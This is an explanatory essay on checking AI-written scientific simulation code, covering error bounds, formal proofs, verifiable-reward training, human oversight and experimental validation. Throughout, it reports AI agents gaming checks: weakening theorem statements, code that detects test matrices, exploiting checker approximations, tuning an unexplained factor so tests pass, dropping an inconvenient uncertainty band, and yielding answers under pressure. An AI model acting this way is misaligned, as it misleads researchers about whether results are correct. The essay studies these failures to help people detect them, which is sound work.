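Yang also counted silent failures in 134 cases, made up of these 72 plus 12 problems used to develop the checks and 50 inputs designed to cause trouble. The silent failure rate was 42% without the Judge, 6% with only the checks before the run, and 1.5% with both sets of checks. The last figure is two cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Both cases involved a choice between possible states, such as the direction in which a loaded column buckles, and the checks cannot determine which state is right.

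Yang, the paper's only author, is the sole founder of the company that develops the system and calls this a significant conflict of interest. A coordinator from outside the company managed the 72 tasks. Three outside researchers repeated only the 12 problems that Yang had used to design the checks. Oddly, the figures imply that, without the Judge, about 34% of the inputs designed to cause trouble failed silently, a smaller share than the 47% of the scientists' ordinary problems that went wrong.

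### What "certified" means

Yang describes the successful results as having certified error bounds. The bound adds up the errors from each step of the calculation, multiplying each by the most that later steps could amplify it:

total error ≤ Σ Lₖ εₖ

Here εₖ is the discretisation error in step k and Lₖ is the amplification factor. The formula limits how far the computed answer can be from the solution of the problem in spec.md. A model writes that file, so the certificate is only as good as the model's understanding of the request, as Yang acknowledges. The model wrote wrong equations for four of 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests. The Judge detected all four because the units clashed or a parameter was physically impossible, but one needed a person to clarify the request.

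A conductivity of 1.01 is physically possible and causes no unit mismatch. If the model wrote it into the rod's spec.md, all five checks could pass. On 40 intervals, a rigorous bound could then certify a midpoint temperature of 0.9906 to within 0.0007, although the rod the user asked for reaches 1.

The user can remedy this by comparing the file with their own specification before the solver runs, as with the physics contract behind the Intent Fidelity Score.

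### Proofs about numerical programs

Mathematical proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions, which no set of tests can do. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) proved a small C program for the one-dimensional wave equation correct, and a computer checked every step. The proof shows that the numerical method's answer approaches the exact solution as the grid spacing and time step shrink, that the rounding error stays within a proven limit, and that the program carries out the method without running past the ends of its arrays or producing numbers too large to store.

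To connect the proof to the program, the researchers annotated the code with comments stating what it should compute. These comments specify both the error of the method and the rounding error (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2011, *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*). A tool then turned the code and comments into theorems, which the researchers proved with automatic provers and the proof assistant Coq.

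The proof does not show that the wave equation suits the physical system. It also assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor works. Most importantly for a user who cannot derive the equations, the statement being proved may be wrong or incomplete. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only a value between 0 and 1. A program that always returns the same number in that range meets this specification, so they still consider testing necessary.

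The conductivity in the theorem has to come from the user's specification, as it must in a manufactured source term. If an agent copies the value from the faulty rod code, the proof succeeds with k = 1.01.

AI agents have made such proofs much easier to obtain. In Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues' (2026) *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, an agent running GPT-6 Astra used the proof assistant Lean to prove the accuracy of the standard second-order difference formulas that correspond to the rod's formula in two and three dimensions. This took ten minutes.

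The agents' theorem statements were less reliable than their proofs. When one agent could not prove a theorem about functions of several variables for a fourth-order formula, it substituted the one-variable version, although the researchers had told it that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" (`sorry` is Lean's marker for a missing proof). After they repeated this instruction, the agent restored the original theorem and marked it as unproved, and a specialised prover called Aristotle finished the proof in about 12 minutes. Another agent sometimes added an inequality it should have proved to the theorem's assumptions, before it had explicit rules against doing so. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that human experts still have to audit the statements.

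In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) describe a safer division of labour. Their AI agents are building VSCL, a Lean library of numerical analysis with about 48,000 theorems and lemmas. One agent writes a statement from a textbook, and others compare it with the source. An agent tries to prove the statement only after this review, and it may not change the wording. Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing agents can still share a mistake. The library's error bounds also assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer's format, and connecting them to compiled programs remains future work. A user can therefore get a proof about a standard method fairly easily, but probably can't yet get one about a whole new simulation code.

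### Numerical error as a reward

Developers can also use a fixed checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* describes this for solvers of eight equations, including those for shallow water and for chemicals that react as they spread. The reward is

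R = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−D/2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the error relative to a hidden reference solution. D compares the residual of the program's answer with that of the reference, as a fraction of the reference's residual.

Most rewards for code are all or nothing, but this one increases with the solver's accuracy. The faulty rod code, with an error of 0.99%, would receive 82% of the credit for accuracy. If the residual factor used the two-step formula from the independent residual test, with the correct code's answer as the reference, it would also be 0.82 on 10 intervals, for a total reward of 0.67. On 40 intervals, the faulty code's residual is much larger relative to the correct code's, so the factor would fall to 0.04 and the total to 0.03. Training would therefore penalise this fault heavily on fine grids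 but barely discourage it on coarse ones. The study's one-dimensional problems used 64 or 128 grid points.

The researchers trained three small models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate a collection of 71 solvers, then practised on 512 problems with varying grids, physical parameters and starting conditions. An attempt counted as a success if its error was at most 1%, so the faulty rod code would have passed. The largest model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 6% to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model that newer models have since overtaken, reached 24% without this training.

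The improvement partly carried over to ten equations not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 57% of these cases at least once in eight attempts, compared with 28% after imitation alone. When the researchers rewarded this model only for programs that ran, its success rate on the training equations was 58%, compared with 71% when they also rewarded accuracy. The two versions' programs ran about equally often, so the accuracy reward improved the numerical answers.

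A mistake in the training material could spread to every solver the model later writes, so the researchers audited their 71 solvers by refining the grid, using manufactured solutions and comparing results with published ones. The paper reports results from manufactured solutions for only two of the eight equations, and it calls the audit adequate for its purpose but incomplete. Its tables also show some mislabelling. One solver is named after the multigrid method but uses conjugate gradients, a different way of solving the same equations. Such a solver can still give correct answers, but anyone who inferred its expected behaviour from its name could misjudge a test.

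### Why optimisation weakens a check

Passing a check is evidence that a program is right because a wrong program would probably have failed. Suppose a wrong program has a 10% chance of passing. If an agent can submit ten different wrong versions, and their chances are independent, at least one will pass about 65% of the time. Training also makes wrong programs more likely to pass, on a larger scale, because it rewards any program that passes, right or wrong. It can also teach the model habits that help it pass the check, which the model then applies to other people's problems.

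On 10 intervals, the faulty rod code happened to have a smaller error than the correct one. A search that adjusted the conductivity to minimise the error on this grid would go further and settle on k = 1.0083, which gives zero error at every grid point. On 20 intervals, the same program is off by 0.0062 in the middle, more than the user's tolerance.

Something similar happened in a public contest in the summer of 2026. Contestants wrote fast graphics-processor programs that split a matrix into two simpler factors, and the organisers invited them to use AI agents. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the five leading entries, all of which had passed every official test. They tested the entries on new matrices from the contest's generator, using the same accuracy checker. The winner failed 155 of 1,050 tests, and the others failed between 3 and 357. The organisers' much slower baseline passed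 every test. The contestant with 357 failures had reported running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in 15 days.

Four of the five entries contained code that detected the generator's matrices and handled them differently. That rate is high, but the sample is small and comes from a speed competition, and Fountoulakis and colleagues do not establish how much of the code agents wrote. The best comparable figure for ordinary use comes from Hamdi and colleagues, who found that agents had altered or reinterpreted a test in 12% of wrong submissions. Neither figure is the probability that an agent will cheat on a particular user's simulation.

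A search can also exploit a checker's numerical approximations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the checker tested only a discrete version of this condition, and the search exploited the difference.

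If a checker tests for negative values only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, it will pass −sin²(10πx), which is zero at those points but falls as low as −1 between them. An ordinary candidate is unlikely to have this shape, but a search rewarded for passing may find it, even without any intention to deceive.

An AI system that is allowed to modify its own checker can make it less accurate. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, a 2025 paper on using AlphaEvolve to find hard cases for algorithms, describes having AlphaEvolve speed up its own checker. The biggest challenge was to stop it from producing a faster checker that gave wrong results.

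### Checks that are harder to fit

The simplest defence is to hide some checks from the agent, such as a second manufactured solution. A hidden check is less useful once the agent has revised its program in response to it, so after each repair the user needs to run a new hidden check as well as the old one.

Users can create new checks with almost no effort by choosing parameters, such as a conductivity, at random. The contest audit suggests this works well, because new matrices from the same generator exposed all five entries. But the entries could also recognise the generator, so varying only the numbers may not be enough. Also changing the form of the problem, for example from a sine-shaped heat source to a polynomial one, makes a fitted program more likely to fail.

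Rigorous bounds can close the gaps left by approximation. Suppose a function is at least 0.2 at points spaced 0.1 apart, and a proof shows that its slope stays between -2 and 2. Every point is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the function is at least 0.1 everywhere, regardless of how it was produced.

Rounding errors need a separate check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that used rounded numbers, followed by a check in exact fractions. The logarithms could not be written as exact fractions, so the researchers replaced each with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, whichever could not overstate the result. An error in the search could therefore make the result worse than necessary, but could not make it look better than it was.

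Fountoulakis and colleagues recommend the same approach for simulations where possible, with a check that certifies the particular answer rather than the program. If the discretised equations are written as Ax = b and the program returns x̂, a simple form of their bound is

relative error ≤ cond(A) × ‖b − Ax̂‖ / ‖b‖

The condition number, cond(A), measures how strongly the system can magnify errors, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For the rod on 40 intervals, the condition number is about 648. If A comes from the specification with k = 1, the correct code's residual is close to rounding error and the bound is tiny. The faulty code's residual is 0.99% of b, which gives a bound of about 640%, too large to certify the code. Multiplying the equations by an approximate inverse of A before computing the bound can reduce this to about 1%, the actual difference between the two codes. The bound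 covers only the solution of the discretised equations, so the discretisation error has to be added.

An agent cannot pass a rigorous check by finding a better approximation to the wrong answer, but the check still depends on someone stating the problem correctly. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a computer-assisted proof about a machine-learning algorithm. The researchers checked the proof in exact arithmetic with two programs that use different algebra software. They note that a mistake in the shared specification would affect both programs, so they list each computed statement beside the step of the proof that uses it. For the rod, the user can similarly write the source of every number in A and b beside it, starting with k.

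## What the human overseer contributes

In a project described in *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026), asking where a number came from exposed an error that the tests had missed. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions to produce CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. The tests existed before the code, and an established program, CLASS-PT, was the reference code.

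Nguyen recorded 15 problems and counts ten as solved by the agent alone. Most of these were mistakes in units, conventions or copied formulas, which caused a numerical mismatch with CLASS-PT. Nguyen helped the agent solve two more faster by noticing that results were the wrong size, which comparing the shapes of curves could not reveal. One was an extra factor of h³, where h describes the expansion rate of the universe and is about 0.67. This factor makes every value about 70% too small but doesn't change the curve's shape. A non-specialist could also have noticed this by comparing a single number with the reference.

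The other three problems needed Nguyen's judgement. Nguyen had to redesign part of the calculation, reject a number that the agent had tuned, and identify the formula that should replace it.

### 33 sessions in the wrong design

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. Later motions of matter partly smooth it out. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion toward or away from Earth also changes the redshift. In maps made this way, the smoothing is stronger along the line of sight than across it.

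The agent's design averaged the clustering over all directions with formulas worked out in advance and applied a single smoothing factor, which assumes equal smoothing in every direction. A simplified calculation with two directions shows the problem. If structure grows at a typical rate of f = 0.7, the signal is (1 + f)² = 2.89 times as strong along the line of sight as across it. The exponent that governs the smoothing in Nguyen's formula is larger by the same factor, so if 60% of the ripple survives across the line of sight, only 23% survives along it.

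Correct average: (1 × 0.60 + 2.89 × 0.23) / 2 = 0.63

Average signal times average smoothing: 1.945 × 0.415 = 0.81

The shortcut is 28% too high. At a larger scale, where the exponents are half as big, it is 13% too high, so no single coefficient corrects both scales.

The agent adjusted coefficients of this kind for 33 sessions. Each change improved some of the six direction-dependent outputs and worsened others, and the errors ranged from 8% to 86%. Nguyen then tried a prompt that required no knowledge of physics, asking the agent to consider whether its design could represent the problem at all. The agent defended the design and kept tuning. It stopped only when Nguyen told it that the smoothing depends on direction. It then rewrote the calculation in one session, computing each direction separately before averaging, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

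The agent had come across the right treatment in its first sessions, when it mapped both versions of the calculation in CLASS-PT, but it chose the simpler one. Nguyen did not test whether "try the other version" would have been enough of a hint. A non-specialist could have given that hint, so the case doesn't show that only a physicist could have ended the deadlock.

### A factor that passed every test

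After the redesign, two of the nine outputs were still off by 1–2%. The agent introduced a factor α to scale one correction in the formula, searched values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1%. It saved this version, which passed every test.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that α came from neither. The factor compensated for smoothing that still ignored direction in one part of the calculation. Three lines of code fixed that part, and all nine outputs then passed without any tuned number. According to Nguyen, the version with 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for any universe with different parameters.

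When Nguyen also set α to zero, outputs that had passed before showed errors of more than 1%. This test shows that the result depends on the factor, but removing a real physical term can have the same effect, so the user still has to ask where the factor comes from. The counterpart in the rod example is the conductivity of 1.0083, which removes all the error on 10 intervals but appears nowhere in the specification.

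The two failures would have affected a non-specialist very differently. The wrong design kept failing its tests, so the user would have lost time but known that the code was wrong. With α = 0.27, the tests passed, and the user would probably have accepted the code.

### How well the supervision practices worked

Nguyen credits three practices with catching what the reference tests missed: testing at varied parameter values, keeping a log shared by all sessions, and forbidding numerical corrections without a physical reason. However, the details of the case show that each practice had mixed results.

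Tests at varied parameter values were in use from the start but did not catch the 0.27. The log kept later sessions from repeating solved problems, but it did not show that the agent was stuck, because every entry described a new and sensible attempt. Nguyen now suggests calling in a person after about five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have prompted a human check around session 30 instead of session 56. The instructions also prohibited unexplained corrections from the start, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula and did not report a violation, so the rule worked only because Nguyen enforced it.

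Nguyen concludes that the code could be trusted mainly because of the supervision, rather than the model's capability. The project cannot establish this, since Nguyen did not repeat it with a stronger model or a different supervisor. Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so the case provides little evidence of how often a supervisor's intuition would be wrong. The record of who solved what is based partly on memory, because the session transcripts no longer exist. The appendix lists ten problems that the agent handled alone, but one of them is the introduction of the 0.27, so a stricter count would be nine.

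### A supervisor from outside the field

Mishra-Sharma supervised an agent without being able to supply the missing physics. The target was agreement with CLASS to 0.1%. A non-specialist can justify such a target without deriving anything, because CLASS typically agrees that closely with CAMB, the other established solver of its kind. Mishra-Sharma reports agreement within one percent, which is looser than the target.

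The agent had trouble with gauge conventions, the choices of coordinates in which cosmologists write their equations. It also spent hours on bugs that Mishra-Sharma thinks a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Comparing its results with CLASS still let the agent keep making progress without a specialist. Testing at only one set of parameter values was a more serious mistake, but an overseer can ask which values the tests cover without knowing any cosmology.

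Mishra-Sharma also recommends a loop that sends the agent back to work each time it says it has finished, up to 20 times in the example, until it confirms that it has met the target. This is a good remedy for an agent that stops early, but if the test is weak, it also adds pressure on the agent to find something like the 0.27.

Neither project provides much evidence about problems that lack a reference code. The projects are also not fully independent, because Nguyen's module builds on a solver that the two researchers worked on together.

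### What specialists catch and miss

In *vibe physics*, Harvard professor Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in December 2025. Schwartz chose a problem that a specialist could solve alone, which was to predict the shape of the debris from colliding electrons and positrons at a point where the usual approximations fail.

The first draft looked professional, but the agent had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. When Schwartz asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty, the agent left out one kind because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong. The agent had copied it unchanged from a different physical system, and it looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first. Confirming it took hours, but the agent then needed only a short instruction to derive the right formula.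 Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the details, but in a few places they missed the same terms as the agent.

The agent did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the field's standard ones, such as taking limits in which the answer must reduce to a known result. The agent then did each in about five minutes, and each revealed errors. This suggests that the missing knowledge is often which checks to ask for, and a non-specialist can find some of that in a textbook.

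Schwartz's expertise was harder to replace when the agent changed its answer. Asking it to check again often turned up further errors, but under sustained pressure it tended to give whatever answer Schwartz seemed to want. A specialist can usually tell a real correction from a concession. A user who can't needs to ask for a calculation to compare with the specification, because a changed answer alone is not evidence. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5 and may well give in to pressure less.

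Specialists can also miss errors in their own field. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, retells the experience of Paul Sutter, an astrophysicist who published his own account in August 2026. Sutter had used AI to help rewrite an algorithm that looks for voids, the vast gaps in the distribution of galaxies, and the new version ran ten times as fast. He presented it to collaborators in February 2026, and ten minutes into the talk one of them said that something seemed off. The code handled the edges of the surveyed region incorrectly, which made every calculation after that step wrong.

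Sutter knew the subject, but someone else had to notice the problem. Such cases become public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often AI-written code fails, but they do suggest that a brief check by a second specialist can be very valuable.

### Delegating only what the user can validate

Engelhardt proposes a principle called validation authority, according to which delegation is safe exactly where the person delegating can still validate the output. Engelhardt lists five tasks that must stay with people:

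1. Posing the problem
2. Choosing the physical model and taking responsibility for its assumptions
3. Predicting the result before the run, without the tool
4. Deciding which checks count as evidence
5. Taking final responsibility for the result

Engelhardt holds that posing the problem, choosing the model and taking final responsibility remain human tasks however good AI becomes, because they are part of what doing science means. The argument for also leaving the choice of checks to humans is that a system cannot sensibly decide what counts as evidence about itself. That argument is weaker when a different AI model proposes the checks and the user compares them with a textbook.

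The principle is sound but hard to apply, because people may not know whether they can validate an output. Sutter missed the error despite having the knowledge to catch it, while Mishra-Sharma lacked the knowledge but could validate a good deal with the help of CLASS. The ability to validate an output therefore depends on available references and colleagues as well as the user's knowledge. Confidence is a poor substitute for this ability. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more.

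Planting an error in the solver tests more directly what a user can validate. If a copy with one coefficient changed by 1% passes the user's checks, the user cannot validate that coefficient to within 1%, however well they understand the physics.

Evidence from teaching is limited. Engelhardt cites interviews with 19 physics undergraduates who used AI for modelling. The productive students gave the AI small steps and checked constantly, while those who relied on it too much accumulated false assumptions about their own models. Engelhardt admits that nobody yet knows whether predicting first helps students find planted errors or whether they just learn to do the checks by rote.

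### Are manufactured solutions out of reach?

Engelhardt considers manufactured solutions too advanced for such students because using them "requires engaging the code as code". But the method treats the program as a black box, and applying it to the rod took only one line of computer algebra and a spreadsheet.

Some steps, such as choosing a suitable solution, need expertise, but written instructions can cover them for a smooth problem and a textbook method. Schwartz's agent ran standard checks within minutes of being given their names, and Yang's system runs convergence checks without being asked. Finding the cause of a failed test requires working through the code, but the user can leave that to the agent.

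Engelhardt's claim is therefore too strong for problems like the rod. It is more convincing for problems with shocks or several interacting kinds of physics, and for new methods whose formal order isn't in any book. The tester in the blind test at Sandia was an expert who had written the program, and nobody seems to have measured how well non-specialists do with the same method.

### Non-experts as judges of expert work

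Scalable oversight is the wider problem of judging AI work beyond one's own expertise. Many experiments on it use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. A non-expert supervises a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than an expert, who evaluates the outcome. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that success is measured by how close the results under non-expert supervision come to those under expert supervision.

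In an early experiment from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone.

Later experiments often use debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 non-experts on little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

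The second result should concern anyone who relies on an agent's explanation of its own code, since the agent is also a single adviser defending one answer. Debate improved accuracy modestly. Judges were still wrong in more than two out of five cases after the debate, while guessing would be wrong in half. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

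Presentation can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The effect of any single trick was too uncertain to confirm. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so presentation may have less influence in ordinary explanations.

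These experiments asked people to weigh arguments, but a person checking a simulation can often take a measurement instead, as when the faulty rod code's error stops shrinking on finer grids. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related point that splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, even though experts will still disagree about some of the pieces. For a simulation, it is easy to judge the number a test returns but much harder to judge whether the tests cover enough.

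None of these experiments used simulation code, and no published one that did has come to light.

### An experiment with simulation code

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. The participants would be scientists and engineers who can state a physical problem but have never studied numerical methods. Each would receive a specification and an AI-written solver, and would accept or reject the solver based on whether they thought its error was within a stated tolerance. Half the solvers would be correct, and each of the others would contain one fault that pushes its error past the tolerance.

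The choice of faults matters because a checker can catch crude errors, such as a flipped sign, by algebra without understanding the physics. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) warns of this and recommends errors that are internally consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside its range of validity. A conductivity of 1.01 is a good example, because the faulty rod code balances its own heat perfectly. The experiment should also include mistakes that agents have actually made, since planted ones may be easier to find. A specialist would have to confirm that each fault is an actual error.

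Participants would work in one of four groups:

- The first can run the code and look at plots.
- The second can also question the agent that wrote it.
- The third reads a debate between two models about whether the code is correct.
- The fourth gets written instructions for a residual check and a manufactured solution on three grids.

Specialists would judge the same solvers without restrictions.

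A participant who rejected everything would catch every fault, so the score should average the share of faulty solvers rejected and the share of correct solvers accepted. Rejecting everything then scores 50%. The benefit of each kind of help is the fraction of the gap to the specialists that it closes:

gap closed = (score with help − score with plots only) / (specialists' score − score with plots only)

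If people score 55% with plots and 75% with the written instructions, and specialists score 90%, the instructions close 20 of the 35 percentage points between people with plots and specialists, or 57% of the gap. Each group would need about 95 independent judgements of faulty solvers to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of faults caught, which is well within the size of the debate studies.

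Participants should also estimate the error in the result and say how confident they are. If the fourth group caught more faults but the second group was more confident, users would have a good reason to distrust explanations. The experiment would also test whether manufactured solutions are too difficult for non-specialists.

### Questions that need no derivation

A non-specialist can already ask many of the questions that Nguyen and Schwartz asked. Each question should get the agent to produce evidence that the user can examine without relying on the agent's word.

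| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| What does this number correspond to in the theory? | A page in a book or paper for every constant that is not in the specification |
| What happens if you set it to zero, or to 1? | The test results before and after |
| At which other parameter values do the tests pass? | Results for values that the user picks once the code is finished |
| Which other methods or versions did you find, and what does each assume? | A list, with the reason for rejecting each one |
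| Has the error been falling? | The error after each session |
| Which checks do specialists in this field run? | Names that the user can look up, then the results |
| Did you drop, smooth or adjust anything in this plot? | The raw numbers and the plotting script |
| What did you decide that I did not? | Every choice that the specification left open |

Engelhardt asks students the last question in oral examinations. For the rod, the first question is enough to expose the fault, because no page supports a conductivity of 1.01. The user has to check the book, though, because Schwartz's agent sometimes produced plausible justifications for coefficients it had never derived.

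Asking about a particular number is also better than asking whether the code is right. Nguyen's general request to reconsider the design achieved nothing, while the question about α got a correct answer at once. The question about rejected versions might have led Nguyen's agent back to the right part of CLASS-PT, but nobody has tested that.

If a number still has no source, or the error has not fallen for several sessions, the user needs a specialist. The user can send the specification, one plot and the list of unexplained numbers, which together are little enough for a busy colleague to look at.

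## Comparing with experiment and deciding whether to rely on the result

The checks so far don't test whether the equations in the specification are the right ones, and a code can solve those equations perfectly but still give wrong results for the real system. Validation can reveal such errors by comparing the results with measurements.

Suppose someone builds the rod, heats it as specified and measures a temperature of 0.95 in the middle, give or take 0.02. On a fine grid, the correct code gives 1.00. The code contains no mistake, but the real rod also loses heat through its sides to the surrounding air, which the specification ignored. If the air is at temperature zero and the loss is proportional to the rod's temperature, the equation should be

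−k u″ + b u = f

where b describes how easily heat escapes. With k = 1 and b = 0.5, the solution is u = 0.952 sin(πx), which agrees with the measurement.

The faulty code gives 0.990 in the middle, which is closer to the measurement than the correct code's result, so a user who skipped code verification and compared the results with the experiment would prefer the faulty code. In its handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) recommends verifying a model before comparing it with measurements. Otherwise, people may blame the model's design for a coding mistake, or accept a model whose errors they have not found. The experiment could not replace code verification here, because a measurement with an uncertainty of 2% cannot reveal a 1% error in the conductivity.

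### Designing the comparison

The user should decide what counts as agreement before seeing the results because, according to NASA's handbook, pressure of time or money can influence what people accept once they know the results. The criterion also has to suit the decision. The 0.005 tolerance in the rod's specification limits the numerical error. Someone who only wants to know whether the rod will melt can accept a much larger mismatch with experiment.

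Both the simulation and the measurement are uncertain. ASME (2026) lists a standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, VVUQ 20, that takes both into account. It starts with the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D, then combines the uncertainties:

E = S − D

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty from the refinement study, u_input is the uncertainty from inputs such as the conductivity, and u_D is the measurement uncertainty. Adding the squares assumes that the three are independent. The error in the equations themselves then probably lies between E − u and E + u.

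For the rod, E is 0.05. The numerical uncertainty is about 0.0006, the measurement contributes 0.02, and the conductivity contributes 0.01 if the manufacturer states it to within 1%. The combined uncertainty is 0.022, so the equation probably makes the temperature 0.03 to 0.07 too high. The heat loss accounts for 0.048.

With a thermometer accurate only to 0.1, the same difference of 0.05 would have been well within the uncertainty, and the user would not have noticed the missing heat loss. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires the two uncertainty intervals to overlap at least partly, but large uncertainties make overlap easy to achieve. The user should therefore report u along with any claim of agreement.

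### A blood pump

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had several laboratories measure the flow in a simple benchmark blood pump so that others could test their simulations against the results. *Optimization of a centrifugal blood pump designed using an industrial method* tested its simulation procedure against those measurements before relying on it for a different pump.

The benchmark pump turned at 3,500 revolutions per minute and moved 6 litres per minute. On a plane just below the top of the blades, the measured maximum speed was 8.7 ± 0.5 metres per second. The simulation gave 7.18, about 17% less.

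The lowest speed within the measurement's uncertainty is 8.2 metres per second, so the simulation's uncertainty would have to be at least 1.02 metres per second, or 14%, for the intervals to overlap. *Resistance valves in circulatory loops have a significant impact* reports another simulation of the same pump at the same speed and flow rate, which gives a rough idea of how large the numerical part of that uncertainty might be. The pressure rise across the pump was 215.2, 232.0 and 236.9 millimetres of mercury on grids of about 4, 8 and 20 million cells.

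The cube roots of the cell-count ratios give refinement factors of about 1.26 and 1.33. With these factors, the three results imply an observed order of nearly 6, which is implausible for the second-order methods common in such programs. The grids are probably too coarse or too unevenly refined for the three-grid formula. Assuming second order and a safety factor of 3 gives a grid convergence index of about 8%. The medium and fine grids differ by only 2%, but the fine grid also has an error.

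The 8% figure is for pressure and comes from a different study, so it may not apply to the speed. If it did, the simulated speed would lie between 6.6 and 7.8 metres per second, still below 8.2. The rest of the gap could come from the treatment of turbulence, the pump's exact geometry or the inputs.

Whether a 17% error is acceptable depends on the purpose. According to *Experimental Validation of Large Eddy Simulation as a Benchmark*, stresses in the flow have a substantial effect on blood damage. In turbulent flow, these stresses grow roughly with the square of the speed, so a speed that is 17% too low could make them about a third too low. That error matters much more for estimating blood damage than for comparing the overall flow patterns of two designs.

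### Tuned models and predictions beyond the data

A user who sees the rod's mismatch may ask the agent to make the simulation fit. The easiest way is to raise the conductivity to 1.051, which gives 0.952 in the middle. Engineers call this calibration, and it is legitimate if they disclose it, but they can no longer use the same data to test the model. NASA's handbook recommends calibrating with only part of the data and keeping the rest for validation.

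The held-out data have to come from different conditions from the data used for tuning. For this heat source, the tuned equation and the equation with heat loss give exactly the same temperature everywhere along the rod, so adding thermometers would not help tell them apart. Testing a longer rod would. If the rod is twice as long and the source is stretched to match, f = π² sin(πx/2), the temperature at the middle reaches 3.33 with heat loss, but the tuned equation predicts 3.81, which is 14% too high. Heat loss matters more in the longer rod because the heat has farther to travel to the ends.

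NASA calls the range of conditions in which a model has matched measurements the model's domain of validation. One example in NASA's handbook is a program that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when other parts of the station shade them. The program uses a simplified shape for the station and includes little of the light reflected from nearby hardware, but its predictions matched data from orbit across the full range of operation. NASA gives it the highest level for validation.

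People often need predictions outside this domain, where nobody can measure the error. The quality of the physics and the numerical method matters more there, and NASA recommends extending the tests whenever possible. The user can also run every version of the equations that fits the existing data and report the spread. For the longer rod, this gives a range from 3.3 to 3.8, which shows the uncertainty better than either number alone but still leaves out any effect that nobody has thought of.

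### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The main standards for simulations require more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence required on how much a decision relies on the simulation and on the consequences if the decision is wrong. The 2018 edition, which is still current, covers medical devices, but ASME considers it general enough for other fields.

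FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on V&V 40. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained its nine steps in a webinar of the same name. The manufacturer first states the question, describes the simulation's role in answering it and assesses the risk. The question has to be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" An example is whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.

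The manufacturer then plans what evidence to collect and explains in advance why it would be enough. For each part of the evidence, it sets out a scale of rigor and picks a level that suits the risk. The FDA does not prescribe the level. A laboratory comparison, for example, could use one sample, several samples, or enough samples for a statistical conclusion. After collecting the evidence, the manufacturer judges whether it is adequate and writes a report.

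A simulation can also play a limited role in a decision. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to the tibial tray, a part of a knee implant. The simulation identifies the tray size most likely to fail, so that engineers can put that size through a physical fatigue test. A mistake in the simulation could still lead them to test the wrong size, but the decision also depends on the physical test.

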